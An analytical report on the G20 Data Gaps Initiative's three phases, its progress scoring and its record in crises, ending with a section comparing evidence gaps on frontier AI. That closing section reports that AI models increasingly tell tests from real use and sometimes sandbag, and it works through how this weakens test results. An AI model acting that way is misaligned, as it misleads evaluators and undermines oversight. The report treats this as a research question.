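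The FSB had detailed definitions and tables for securities financing data by November 2015, but nearly ten years later only four countries were reporting, because the legal power to collect the data was incomplete. Private credit has the opposite problem. Many of the lenders are insurers or funds that already answer to some regulator, but a regulator can't order firms to report their private credit until it has decided what to count.

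A legal definition may not be enough, either. EU rules define a loan-originating fund as one that mainly makes loans, or whose own loans are worth at least half its net assets. Yet the FSB found no category for private credit funds in the EU's regulatory and statistical data. The definition also leaves out insurers that make the same kind of loan.

The yearly monitoring exercise needed no new powers because national statisticians had already collected the underlying figures, but it inherited the limits of those figures. Starting with existing statistics was still the right choice because it gave authorities a rough idea of where non-bank finance was growing long before they could have agreed on a reporting template. It could also help them decide where new powers were worth seeking.

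Authorities can also get some information about an unregulated firm from the regulated firms it deals with. A family office may have no duty to report, but the banks that lend to it do. This would work best if all the office's lenders reported, identified it in the same way and sent the data to an authority that could add them together. If two of its five banks were in countries that did not share data, the authority would see only part of the office's borrowing and might think the office was safe. The FSB described the reporting problem for family offices and similar firms as "particularly acute and difficult to resolve".

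## How progress was checked over three phases

The IMF and FSB could ask governments to collect better data but could not penalize those that didn't. They relied instead on showing finance ministers each year which countries had done the work. In their October 2021 report, IMF and FSB staff called this a "peer pressure mechanism".

### The yearly routine

The lead agency for each recommendation develops the method and helps countries apply it. In the third phase, for example, the FSB leads on lending by fintech companies and the OECD on household wealth. The Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics coordinates the agencies and, according to the IMF's web page *G20 Data Gaps Initiative*, works out which agency should take responsibility for each gap.

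The 2025 cycle shows how the checking works. In June more than 260 people attended a conference in Cape Town or online, where teams of experts described progress on each recommendation. National coordinators then completed a survey on the status of each gap in their own economy. The experts had also rated every economy, and the IMF used their rating wherever a coordinator did not reply. In October the results went to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, with a table of each economy's status on each gap.

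In the first phase, IMF and FSB staff also consulted G20 governments one at a time. In June 2011 they suggested that countries assess themselves to keep the findings of those talks up to date. Ten years later, self-assessments were routine, and the IMF and FSB published them alongside the progress reports.

The agencies also wrote handbooks to help countries, and when compilers asked for a tool to calculate how widely banks' soundness indicators varied, the IMF built one. Workshops let countries learn from each other and added some pressure, because an official who promises data in front of colleagues from other countries has a reason to deliver it.

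But the pressure had limits. In March 2021, several economies told an IMF workshop they would start reporting the currencies of their foreign assets and debts by the end of that year. Eight G20 economies were already doing so. In their closing report of June 2022, IMF and FSB staff still counted eight and wrote that several others planned to start by the end of 2021.

Support at home probably mattered more. The closing report credits central banks and finance ministries with making the case for funding the statistical programmes. A statistical office that needs money can point to a commitment its minister endorsed at the G20. The IMF's data standard also helped, because its rule on quarterly investment positions bound every subscriber, whereas the DGI could only make recommendations.

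### Concepts first, 2009 to 2015

The first phase mostly produced definitions, handbooks and draft forms, and it also improved some existing data collections. By June 2011, 18 G20 economies were reporting soundness indicators, up from 15 a year earlier, but only ten reported them at least quarterly.

In these early years, "completed" could mean very different things. The June 2011 report described the recommendation on complex structured products as completed after the international organisation of securities regulators had published disclosure principles and held the first meeting of a research committee. The principles were guidance for national regulators, who still had to decide what sellers must disclose.

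The recommendation on credit default swaps was to count as complete once central banks had reported data for the end of June 2011. Eleven economies, seven of them G20 members, supplied these statistics. The BIS did not plan to ask the other G20 members for data because their markets were small. This sensibly limited the reporting burden, but it meant that a recommendation could count as complete without data from most of the G20.

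The staffs did not set benchmarks for completion until September 2014, according to the IMF's *G20 DGI Progress Reports and Other Documents*. A year later they reported that the 20 recommendations were substantially complete. The ministers closed the first phase and approved a second, with five years to carry out most of its recommendations.

### Targets and scores, 2015 to 2021

The second phase also had 20 recommendations, some new and others revised. Each country now had specific targets for what data it should publish and how often. Many recommendations had an easier intermediate target for countries with less developed statistics.

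Take the recommendation on securities statistics, which mainly concerned bonds. It had four steps:

1. In 2016 each economy would say which series it intended to supply.
2. By 2018 it would report the value of bonds outstanding, using the amounts that issuers had promised to repay.
3. By 2021 it would report core data on these bonds at market value.
4. Also by 2021, economies with more advanced statistics would report who held the bonds, including how much of each sector's debt every other sector owned.

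All 20 G20 members (19 countries and the EU) made commitments. By the end of 2021, 17 had fully or mostly met their commitments for the 2018 step, 14 for the core 2021 step and 13 for the advanced one. These scores measured each economy against its own commitments. Argentina, for example, now reports 340 series on bonds issued but never committed to reporting who holds them, so that omission could not lower its score.

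The IMF and FSB published the scores in a traffic-light table. Each cell showed whether an economy had met a target, partly met it or not met it. The five FSB members outside the G20 (Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland) could choose which recommendations to follow.

The final counts show a gap between basic reporting and the detail that analysts often need.

| Data | Basic reporting, end-2021 (G20 members) | More demanding reporting, end-2021 (G20 members) |
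|---|---|---|
| Soundness indicators | 20 report at least six | 16 report all seven |
| International investment position | 20 report quarterly | 8 break it down by currency |
| Cross-border banking | 18 report by location of the bank | 10 report whole banking groups with all agreed detail |
| Accounts by sector | 16 report annual financial accounts, at least in part | 10 report quarterly non-financial accounts, at least in part |
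| Public debt | 16 cover central government | 12 cover general government |
| Property prices | 20 report a residential index | 10 report commercial prices |

The currency breakdown shows why the right-hand column matters. Suppose a country's residents own $100 billion of foreign assets and owe $100 billion abroad. If the debts are in dollars and the assets are in a currency that then falls 20 per cent against the dollar, the country owes $20 billion more than it owns.

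Some targets were never tested. The second phase was supposed to include work on the largest insurers, but the agencies suspended that work when international insurance supervisors adopted a new approach to systemic risk. The phase therefore ended without an action plan for the type of company AIG had been.

In June 2022 the IMF (2022) announced the "completion" of the initiative to close the data gaps from the financial crisis. The closing report, published the same day, listed eleven recommendations that some economies had not fully implemented. The third phase included all or part of three of these, and the lead agencies continued the other eight in their ordinary work.

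The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. The IMF and FSB blamed it for slowing progress and extended the deadline by six months to December 2021, but their staff had already warned in October 2019, before the pandemic began, that implementing everything by 2021 would be difficult. Countries also lacked staff and suitable source data, and some had to rebuild their computer systems.

### How long three gaps took to close

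Measured from the original list of October 2009, the time to regular data varied from less than a year to almost ten.

| Gap | Start of regular data | Time from October 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default swaps: types of counterparty | Figures for June 2010 | 8 months |
| Credit default swaps: location of counterparties | Figures for June 2011 | 1 year 8 months |
| International investment position every quarter | September 2014, the IMF's deadline for subscribers | 4 years 11 months |
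| Largest banks: biggest credit exposures | March 2013 | 3 years 5 months |
| Largest banks: detailed balance sheets (United States) | September 2019 | 9 years 11 months |

The swap figures came quickly because central banks had started planning the changes in 2008 and only a few of them had to report. Counting from autumn 2008, the work took closer to three years. The bank template took longest because the authorities had to invent the form, negotiate it with banks and agree on who could see the data.

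The investment position already had an agreed method and a data collection in 2009, yet it still took nearly five years because each country had to do the work separately. Ten G20 members were publishing quarterly figures by June 2011, and all 20 were by mid-2021, though some of the late starters may have begun years earlier. An agreed method saves time, but the time needed also depends on how many organisations have to change their systems.

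### The third phase

In 2021 the G20's ministers asked for a new list of recommendations, which they and the leaders welcomed in autumn 2022. The 14 recommendations cover climate change, the distribution of income and wealth among households, fintech and financial inclusion, and access to data. Work began in 2023 and should end in 2027.

Participation is explicitly voluntary. According to the IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025), the October 2025 progress report, the recommendations apply only as far as they are a national priority and an economy has the resources. Economies can aim for a full target or a "second-best" one. For each gap, they report one of four answers:

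- The gap is closed, meaning that the data are on an official government website.
- The economy is addressing it, or plans to set up a programme to do so.
- It does not matter for the economy.
- It matters, but the economy has other priorities for its money and staff.

The answers for August 2025 cover the 20 G20 members and the five other economies, 25 in total. The last column combines the third and fourth answers.

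| Recommendation | Closed | Being addressed | Not relevant or not a priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Greenhouse gas accounts and carbon footprints | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| 2 Energy accounts | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 Carbon footprints of foreign direct investment | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 Climate finance | 0 | 22 | 3 |
| 5 Physical and transition risks from climate change | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| 6 Subsidies that affect the climate | 0 | 18 | 7 |
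| 7 Spending on climate mitigation and adaptation | 0 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 Household income, consumption and saving | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| 9 Household wealth | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 Fintech credit | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 11 Digital money | 0 | 17 | 8 |
| 12 Financial inclusion through fintech | 0 | 16 | 9 |

Of the 300 answers, 38 (about 13 per cent) reported a closed gap. Another 62 per cent reported work under way or planned, a broad category that includes both economies about to publish and those yet to start a programme.

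A low count of closed gaps can leave out a lot of preparation. Nobody had closed the climate finance gap, but 22 economies had together promised more than 20,000 new data series. Almost all of these economies planned to report green bond issues by the end of 2025. Work on digital money was at an earlier stage. The teams agreed on reporting forms in May 2025, and a trial collection ran from July to November.

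### Access to data that others hold

Recommendations 13 and 14 deal with a problem behind many of the other gaps. Statisticians often need data that other bodies hold, such as private companies' data or the tax records and other administrative data that a government keeps for purposes other than statistics. Recommendation 13 covers access to these data, and recommendation 14 covers sharing between the bodies that hold them.

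Neither asks for a particular set of figures, so progress can't be checked in the usual way, by seeing whether the data are on a website. The expert team instead designed a self-assessment in which a statistical office answers yes-or-no questions about its legal powers, leadership, governance and technical skills. Each area is scored by its share of positive answers, and the four scores are averaged to give a total out of 100, with labels from "Beginning" to "Leading". The method is still experimental.

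An average is a risky way to measure access. Suppose an office scores 100 on leadership, governance and skills but 20 on its legal powers. Its average is 80, which earns the label "Advanced", yet it might have no legal way to obtain the company records it needs. A separate minimum for legal powers would make the score harder to misread.

In the 2025 survey, 11 economies said that access or sharing had improved over the year, 10 reported no change and 4 did not answer. The clearest change was in the EU, which amended its statistics law in December 2024 to give private companies a general obligation to make their data available for European statistics. The IMF cites the law as an example of progress, but it is unclear how much the DGI contributed to it.

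Other obstacles were more ordinary. Some economies had not finished the agreements between their own agencies that statisticians needed before they could use existing records. At a workshop in May 2025, Spain said it was unsure whether EU confidentiality rules let statisticians use supervisory data on digital money. According to the IMF's *2025 DGI-3 Global Conference*, the European Central Bank gave legal conditions as one reason for its slow progress in using administrative data to measure household wealth.

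### Whether a closed gap means usable data

Putting data on an official website is a reasonable minimum, because anyone can check that the data exist. The agencies also sometimes correct the self-assessments. In 2025 the IMF moved South Korea and the EU from "closed" back to "being addressed" on household income, because they were not publishing results within the required 18 months.

Countries also sometimes report their own shortcomings. China reported in 2025 that its figures on its banks' overseas business still fell short of the required quality. South Africa reported no progress on the same statistics.

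Other entries deserve less trust. Five economies counted as having closed the gap on carbon footprints of foreign investment, but they had supplied only the inputs for calculating those footprints. The expert team still had to make the estimates, and each economy had to approve them. The October 2025 progress report also repeated a Turkish plan to send certain figures by September 2024, with no indication of whether they had arrived.

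Singapore told the IMF that it had been submitting repo data to the BIS since January 2022, yet the FSB did not list it among the four countries taking part in the securities financing collection in May 2025. Perhaps the two bodies counted participation differently, but a reader who relied on one body's account would be misled about what the other had reported.

The biggest weakness is that the third-phase survey has no question about whether anyone finds the data useful. The process began in 2009 with analysts describing the information they lacked. The survey mentions data users only for cases where an economy wants to say that a gap doesn't matter to it. An economy can close a gap without consulting them.

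South Africa's work on commercial property prices shows what a traffic light would miss if it tracked only whether a country reported a price index. The central bank had built an annual index from appraisals, and IMF statisticians reviewed the method in 2023. They warned that appraisals can lag behind the market and asked whether refining the index for the national accounts was worth the cost. The bank's financial stability staff wanted early signs of trouble, and rental yields, vacancy rates and sentiment surveys could be valuable additions for that purpose. The bank then changed its plans to put financial stability first.

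The IMF and its partners are considering common rules for retiring a recommendation. The proposal would require an agreed method, a reporting form and at least one round of published data from every economy that committed to a target. Economies that made no commitment would not delay this. On spending related to climate change, nine of the 25 economies said in 2025 that the gap was not an immediate priority. If the other 16 all made commitments and published once, the recommendation could move from implementation to monitoring. One round would show that the form works, but second and third rounds would still be needed for regular data.

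### Adaptation or drift

Seven of the third phase's 14 recommendations concern climate change, and none is mainly about large banks, derivatives or leverage. Whether this is a problem depends partly on the DGI's purpose. If that is to meet whatever data needs the G20 considers most pressing, the ministers were entitled to change its focus. The planners of 2010 had also wanted the collection of statistics to adapt.

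Some of the new topics also have precedents, such as household distribution, which is on both lists in the FSB comparison of the first two phases. Household distribution matters for financial stability because a country's average debt can look safe while its poorest borrowers are close to default. Floods and storms can damage property that secures bank loans, and digital money could become a new channel for runs. Energy accounts are harder to connect to systemic risk, and they are the recommendation that most economies have completed.

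The case for drift rests more on what lost attention. Measuring leverage across the financial system was a top priority in 2009 but had no recommendation of its own in the second phase. Part of that work continued in the FSB's monitoring of non-banks. Work on securities financing data, which could reveal some of that leverage, was among the tasks handed back to the lead agencies in 2022. The October 2025 report covers these tasks in an annex of notes by country, with no traffic-light ratings or totals. This is likely to weaken peer pressure, because ministers can't see at a glance which countries are behind.

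Similarly, the third phase covers fintech credit, one type of non-bank lending, but has no recommendation on private credit, a much larger market. The FSB has worked on that gap separately, but the G20's yearly progress reports have not tracked it.

New topics also compete for the same statisticians. Several economies told the IMF in 2025 that they lacked staff, money or expertise, and some said that other international projects had come first. Nobody has measured how much third-phase work delayed the unfinished tasks from the second phase, and some of the new work falls to environmental statisticians who would never have worked on bank data. The wider scope seems defensible, but it seems wrong to have stopped scoring unfinished work on systemic risk.

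The agencies planned for their 2026 report to ministers to include a procedure for adding new gaps. In May 2026 the October 2025 report was still the latest on the IMF list, but this doesn't indicate a delay, because the previous three annual reports had all come out in October. According to the IMF's *The Third Phase of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-3) Delivers Insights* (2025), the ministers acknowledged the progress when they met in October 2025, and another global conference was due in June 2026.

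The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026, and its position on the DGI is unclear. That position could matter a great deal because the initiative depends on political support. Participants in the 2025 conference had already listed shifting policy priorities among the main risks to the third phase.

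## What the filled gaps achieved, and what they missed

There is strong evidence that more data exist since the Data Gaps Initiative began, less evidence that the data changed decisions, and very little that crises are now rarer or milder. Most of the evidence comes from the IMF, the FSB and the participating governments, which had an interest in the initiative's success.

### More data, mostly on banks

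One of the few outside checks comes from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Executive Board and is independent of IMF management. According to its report *Behind the Scenes with Data at the IMF* (2016), 101 countries were supplying at least the core soundness indicators by mid-2015, up from 57 in 2007. The number of economies reporting monetary and financial statistics on the IMF's standard form had risen from 83 to 138. The evaluators gave much of the credit to work on the gaps the crisis exposed.

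IMF and FSB staff listed further gains in their 2022 closing report. For example, every G20 economy took part in the 2019 round of the BIS's survey of currency and derivatives markets, which included new data on clearing houses. Some of their summary is generous. They wrote that a majority of participating economies now publish the currencies of their foreign assets and debts, but a table in the same report shows only eight of the 20 G20 members doing so. The claim would be true only if all five of the other participating economies also published these figures, making 13 out of 25.

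*The Managers of Information* (Moschella and Clegg, 2013), an academic study of the initiative's early years, found that coverage was weakest outside the banks. Only five G20 members had submitted soundness indicators for 2006–2012 on the assets of non-bank financial firms, and only three on household debt relative to GDP. Participants at a conference on the indicators thought the response to the crisis had shifted risk to these sectors.

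### What governments say they do with the data

The participating economies, which sponsored the initiative, supplied the closing report's examples of how they had used the new data. No outsider seems to have checked these examples.

| Economy | Data | Reported use | Decision informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Soundness indicators, data on the largest banks, derivatives, securities, cross-border banking | Measuring ties between banks and non-banks, and the effects of forced sales | Policy on systemic risk, with no particular measure named |
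| Netherlands | Accounts by sector, FSB monitoring of non-banks | Understanding a relatively large non-bank sector | None named |
| Japan | Securities financing transactions | Tracking haircuts, collateral and individual firms' trading | None named |
| Brazil | Securities statistics | Adding bonds to its credit statistics | None named |
| China | Accounts by sector | Studying how income divides between companies, government and households | Advice on the distribution of income |
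| Indonesia | House prices | Monitoring demand for property | Loan-to-value limits |
| Canada | Household income and wealth | Following changes during the pandemic | None named |

The clearest example is Indonesia's use of loan-to-value limits, which cap how much a bank may lend against a property. Under an 80 per cent limit, the buyer of a $100,000 home must put down $20,000. If prices are rising too fast, the regulator can lower the limit to 70 per cent. The buyer then needs $30,000, and some buyers drop out. But the report doesn't give the date or size of any change that Indonesia made because of the data.

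Monitoring is useful, since an official who checks a series every quarter may notice something they would otherwise have missed. But most of these examples don't show whether anyone would have acted differently without the data.

The IMF's own economists were less satisfied. About six years after the initiative began, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office surveyed the department that assesses countries' financial systems. Just under a third of respondents thought they had enough data for these assessments. Almost 90 per cent said data problems had hindered their stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe shock.

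Often the data existed but the IMF could not get them. About a third of the respondents blamed legal restrictions, and another third blamed a lack of trust. Data providers told the evaluators in interviews that banking supervisors trust other supervisors most, then central banks, then the BIS, and only then the IMF. This may help explain why supervisors agreed to pool their data in Basel but gave the IMF only totals.

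### The pandemic as evidence

According to the FSB's *Fifth Progress Report* (2020), the second phase had "proven its value" during the pandemic by giving policy makers better access to key information, although further improvement was needed. IMF and FSB staff made a similar claim in 2021 and in their closing report.

The examples in the closing report support a narrower claim, that authorities used the data to assess systemic risk. German authorities ran scenarios for how the pandemic shock might spread between banks and other financial firms, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, considered how the pandemic might affect commercial property. The report doesn't link these analyses to a specific measure.

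The Bank of Japan used records of individual transactions to map the repo market for Japanese government bonds. It examined how the network of borrowers and lenders behaved in March 2020, when the repo rate swung sharply. The study came out in 2021, too late to inform decisions made that March, though it could help with the next episode.

In Canada, quarterly figures showed how the pandemic and government support payments changed the wealth and income of different households. The closing report describes these figures only as "available for use" in calibrating the response. It links to Statistics Canada releases from October 2021, about a year and a half after the first lockdowns, though officials may have had earlier figures.

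### Why the effect on crises is so hard to measure

No controlled comparison has tested whether better data prevent crises or make them easier to manage. The G20 economies all joined the initiative at the same time, so there is no similar group that stayed out. After 2008, governments also made banks hold more capital, and in 2020 they and their central banks gave the economy enormous support. Any of these could explain why the pandemic did not cause a banking collapse.

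Comparing countries that supplied a given series early with those that supplied it late would be a weak test of whether the data affected financial crises. The early countries tend to have better-funded statistical offices, and probably better-funded supervisors too, which might explain any difference in their crises. Serious financial crises are also rare, so there are few cases to compare.

The nearest evidence of a measured benefit comes from an older programme, the IMF's main data standard, launched in 1996. Moschella and Clegg cite a 2005 estimate that participating countries paid about half a percentage point less interest on newly issued bonds, which saves about $5 million a year on a $1 billion bond. The estimate covers borrowing costs, not crises. The standard also may not have caused the difference, because well-run countries may be both more willing to publish data and able to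 borrow at lower rates.

### Data that authorities had and did not use

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that missing data did not explain the failure to foresee the 2008 crisis, which also matters in judging the initiative. The IMF had largely ignored signs of trouble in data on credit growth, debt and risky financial products in the main financial centres. It worried about such trends in emerging markets but not in rich countries. The method its staff later used to spot vulnerable advanced economies would have flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland if applied to the figures available in 2006.

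In spring 2008, IMF staff estimated the financial sector's expected losses without access to any additional data, but by then they knew what to look for. The evaluators considered the estimate remarkable.

Borio (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *The Great Financial Crisis*, arguing that crises happen mainly because people misinterpret statistics and fail to act on them. Officials can disagree about whether a lending boom is healthy growth or a bubble, and they often cannot settle the question from the figures alone. Borio was an economist at the BIS, which had a leading role in collecting the new statistics, so he had no obvious reason to play down their importance.

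Borio pointed to a fairly simple warning sign that had been available in real time. It compares credit and asset prices, especially property prices, with their long-run trends. Suppose an economy's total credit has reached 120 per cent of GDP when its trend is 100 per cent, and house prices are also far above their trend. Either gap alone might have a harmless cause, but the two together have often preceded banking crises. Borio, who had helped develop the indicator, reported that it had also worked on data outside the sample used to build it.

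Some gaps were still real. Authorities lacked data on credit derivatives and had not noticed how heavily European banks depended on borrowing dollars. After the crisis broke out, BIS researchers roughly estimated that dependence using banking statistics the BIS already collected, so even this gap existed partly because nobody had asked the question in time.

Borio thought data on which bank owes what to which other bank were at best "nice to have" for preventing a crisis. He expected more damage from banks holding similar assets and from investors fleeing all of them at once. But for managing a crisis, he wanted these data to be much more detailed and to arrive much faster.

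He did accept that links between institutions can also matter before a crisis. Suppose bank A has capital of 10 and invests 5 of it in shares of bank B, which also has capital of 10. Their capital adds up to 20, but only 15 of it came from outside investors and can absorb the pair's losses, because the 5 that A invested in B is counted twice.

The table of bond insurers that Hsu described fits Borio's distinction reasonably well. It showed American officials which insurers had promised more than they could pay, but the crisis still happened.

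### Archegos, the British pension funds and Credit Suisse

The shocks of 2021 to 2023 came after the G20 had spent more than a decade working on data gaps. The FSB's comparison of the two lists of recommendations lets readers check whether the planners had already identified the data authorities lacked.

| Case | What authorities lacked | Already on the list? | Where the failure mainly lay | Scale |
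|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archegos, 2021 | One firm's total position across all its banks | Partly, under derivatives and non-banks | Access to data, and action inside the banks | More than $10 billion of bank losses, about $5.5 billion of them at Credit Suisse |
| British pension funds, 2022 | Timely figures on leverage and available cash, fund by fund | Leverage was, in 2009 | Data and action | £19.3 billion of emergency bond purchases; no agreed total for losses |
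| Credit Suisse, 2023 | A current view of withdrawals | Large lenders were, ordinary customers were not | Action | CHF 16 billion of the bank's bonds written off |

Archegos had bet on a handful of shares through swaps with several banks. When the shares fell in March 2021, it could not pay, and the banks lost money selling the shares they had bought to cover the swaps. A supervisor who added up all the banks' swaps could have seen how concentrated the bet was, but American rules requiring dealers to report this type of swap to a central database took effect only that November. European rules already required such reports, but nobody put them together in time. The EU's securities regulator later used them to reconstruct how the positions had grown.

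The list of credit exposures in the template for the largest banks might not have revealed much about the danger from Archegos. Archegos and its banks regularly settled gains and losses on the swaps, so the amount owed could stay small while the bet grew to many billions. The estimate of how much an exposure might grow, which the FSB proposed in 2011, was better suited to detecting this danger.

Credit Suisse lost more on Archegos than any other bank, but more reporting would not have fixed its problems because it already had most of the information it needed. A law firm that investigated for the bank's board found that staff had repeatedly seen Archegos exceed its risk limits and that managers had failed to act. Other banks with similar swaps sold faster and lost far less.

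The British case began with pension schemes that used borrowed money to hold government bonds. A fund with £100 million from its investors might borrow £200 million to hold £300 million of bonds. If bond prices fall by 20 per cent, it loses £60 million. Its lenders want more collateral, so it sells bonds. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and the lenders ask for still more collateral. This started to happen in September 2022, after the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The Bank of England had to step in and buy bonds.

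This danger had been foreseen. System-wide leverage was a priority on the G20's 2009 list. In 2018 the Bank of England's financial stability committee examined leverage among non-banks, including pension funds, and called for closer monitoring. The Pensions Regulator surveyed large schemes the following year. Officials still lacked timely figures on individual funds, some of which were registered abroad. But they could have required larger cash reserves without knowing every fund's position, and they waited until after the crisis to do so.

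There is no agreed loss figure, partly because rising interest rates cut both the value of the schemes' bonds and the present value of the pensions they owed. A scheme could therefore lose a third of its assets and still be better funded than before.

Credit Suisse was a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), one of the institutions the G20 had focused on most. Customers withdrew more than CHF 110 billion in the last quarter of 2022. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss authorities said that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later UBS agreed to buy it for CHF 3 billion, with support from the Swiss government and central bank.

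The template's list of a bank's largest funding sources is little help against a run by thousands of wealthy customers, none of whom would be on it. Faster data on withdrawals might have given the authorities a few more days to prepare. But Credit Suisse's weaknesses, including the Archegos loss, had been public for years, and the Swiss regulator knew them in detail. It later reported that its 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 had led to 382 demands for improvement. The regulator argued that it had lacked the legal power to force deeper changes, and critics replied that it had been too slow to use the powers it had.

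In all three cases, someone who could have reduced the danger knew at least part of what was wrong. The argument for more data is stronger for the British funds and Archegos than for Credit Suisse, because no single bank or fund had all the information about them.

### False reassurance

Critics also worry that a published number can make officials feel safer than they should. Borio noted that every economy-wide stress test run before 2008 had missed the approaching crisis. He thought such tests could still mislead policy makers, however much data they used. Risk measures based on market prices have a similar weakness, since they tend to be lowest while danger is building and to jump only when a crisis begins.

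The soundness indicators have this problem too. Moschella and Clegg report later analyses in which the indicators did little to explain how the 2008 crisis developed. IMF staff were more positive about some of the indicators. Both views could be right. The ratio of bad loans to total loans, for example, usually looks healthy during a boom, when borrowers can easily refinance, but is still useful for measuring the damage afterwards.

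Borio still favoured using statistics, with a clear warning about their limits. His own warning sign needs long, comparable series on property prices, which many countries lacked, and it can only start an investigation. Officials need the more detailed data to find out which banks are in danger and why.

But the warnings do not always reach readers. Only half of the IMF staff surveyed for the 2016 evaluation agreed that their published assessments of countries' financial systems had clearly noted problems with data. An internal review in 2014 had called for a fuller disclaimer, but the evaluators still found the old wording in the latest assessments, including some with serious data problems.

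### The assumptions behind the data

Moschella and Clegg called the initiative a "job half done" because the IMF had improved its data collection faster than its ability to understand the data. By their account, only about 2 per cent of the IMF's research output in 2005–2008 examined how trouble in the financial sector spreads. In the 2016 evaluation, two-thirds of the IMF staff surveyed thought the data from the new initiatives would help their work, but half doubted that the IMF could use all of it effectively.

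After the evaluation, IMF management's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Report* (2017) promised a long-term strategy and a ranking of the institution's data needs. The evaluators had reason to doubt that another plan would be enough, because IMF staff had written more than 150 papers on data problems since the 1980s and many of the problems remained.

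Moschella and Clegg also argued that data systems reflect what their founders believe. The IMF had responded to the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997 with new data programmes, and it did so again after 2008. They traced this habit to a belief that markets go wrong mainly because people lack information. Someone who believes this will tend to ask for more data rather than call for tighter rules or question whether markets are inherently unstable.

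The IMF's soundness indicators reflected an assumption about where the risk lay. Its 2004 guide had 12 core indicators and 28 optional ones, and all 12 core indicators concerned banks and other firms that take deposits. Countries that supplied only the core set were therefore monitoring only the part of the financial system that the designers already thought most dangerous. Much of the trouble in the financial crisis that began three years later came from outside that part.

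The broader charge seems less fair to the G20 as a whole, which tightened the rules while it collected data. Moschella and Clegg themselves mention that the largest banks must now hold extra capital. The initiative's planners also knew that their categories might become outdated. But a programme run by statisticians naturally looks for gaps that statistics can fill, and it cannot show whether a supervisor will use the data or has the power to act.

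### The missing comparison with costs

Borio, like the users consulted in 2009, wanted new statistics to pass a cost-benefit test. The initiative never carried out a full cost-benefit test.

The closest substitute is an opinion survey in the 2016 evaluation. Almost three-quarters of the national officials who supply data to the IMF thought its new data initiatives were worth the cost, but 40 per cent thought the IMF asked for too much, and nearly half expected a very heavy burden. The answers covered all of these initiatives and came from government agencies rather than banks.

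Even a tiny reduction in the risk of a crisis would pay for a great deal of reporting. Suppose all the reporting costs $1 billion a year and a global crisis costs $10 trillion. The reporting would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 3 per cent to 2.99 per cent. No study could detect a change that small, so defenders could use this argument to justify almost any new form. It is more practical to compare proposed collections by asking which decision each would inform and what else the same staff could do with their time.

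## What evidence on frontier AI is missing, and who is already collecting it

Several groups have listed what is still unknown about frontier AI. The list with the widest official backing comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Scientific Panel). According to the United Nations, the General Assembly set up the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 and asked it to report every year. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives.

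The Panel's first findings appeared in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It named seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- **Productivity.** Whether faster work on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies.
- **Jobs.** What AI will do to employment, especially for people early in their careers.
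- **Chemical and biological misuse.** How much AI raises the risk of attacks by non-state groups, and under what conditions.
- **Environment.** How much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, and how much pollution and waste it causes.
- **Supply chain.** The full effects of producing AI, from mining and chip making to the disposal of old hardware.
- **Governance.** Whether existing laws, standards and voluntary commitments work in practice.
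- **People and society.** How individuals' dealings with AI add up, over years, to effects on things like civic participation.

The Panel gave these gaps as examples. It did not rank them, name anyone to fill them, set a deadline or design a reporting form. By contrast, each recommendation on the G20's 2009 list had a lead agency and a written plan within about seven months. The two differ partly because the Panel's mandate allows it to inform policy but not prescribe it. The General Assembly also barred the Panel from covering military uses of AI.

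The seven areas leave out some gaps that the Panel described elsewhere in its report. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It also warned about AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, because testing them one at a time cannot reveal dangers that arise when many interact. Only one of the seven areas, chemical and biological misuse, is about a dangerous capability of frontier models. A government that used the list as a work plan would spend most of its effort on economic and social questions.

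The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, focuses on risks from the most capable models. The report sorts ten challenges into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have but outsiders lack, market failures, and weak institutions. The last two groups help explain why evidence is scarce and why people may not act on it. For example, a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival.

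*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the G20's method. It lists the open questions at each stage of risk management and names the groups best placed to work on each one. It also classifies each question by whether experts disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people know what to do but do it badly.

But the groups named are broad. One question is how to link data on where models are used with data on the harm they cause. Those who should answer it include developers, companies that build products on developers' models, intergovernmental organisations and independent researchers. With so many groups named and no deadline, each can wait for the others to act.

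Ziosi and colleagues also warned against judging an area by its number of listed problems, because an area with few entries may not have been studied enough for anyone to say what is missing.

The lists agree that tests of AI models are unreliable and that developers hold much of the evidence. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the lists share contributors. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, and at least four people worked on both that report and the paper on open problems.

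Evidence on frontier AI may be missing because nobody knows how to measure something, because few people use an existing method, or because the developer knows the answer and outsiders don't. Knowing the reason helps in filling the gap. When IMF and FSB staff sorted financial data gaps in 2010, they asked only whether a method existed and whether anyone was collecting the data. With AI, it also matters who already has the information.

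### Nobody knows how to measure it

Nobody can reliably measure what a model would do if it did not suspect it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments they have performed worse than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may therefore lack the skill or may be sandbagging.

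Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has such a skill. If a model with the skill would always show it, a failed test would reduce that chance to zero. But if the model would hide the skill half the time, the chance after a failed test is still:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11 per cent

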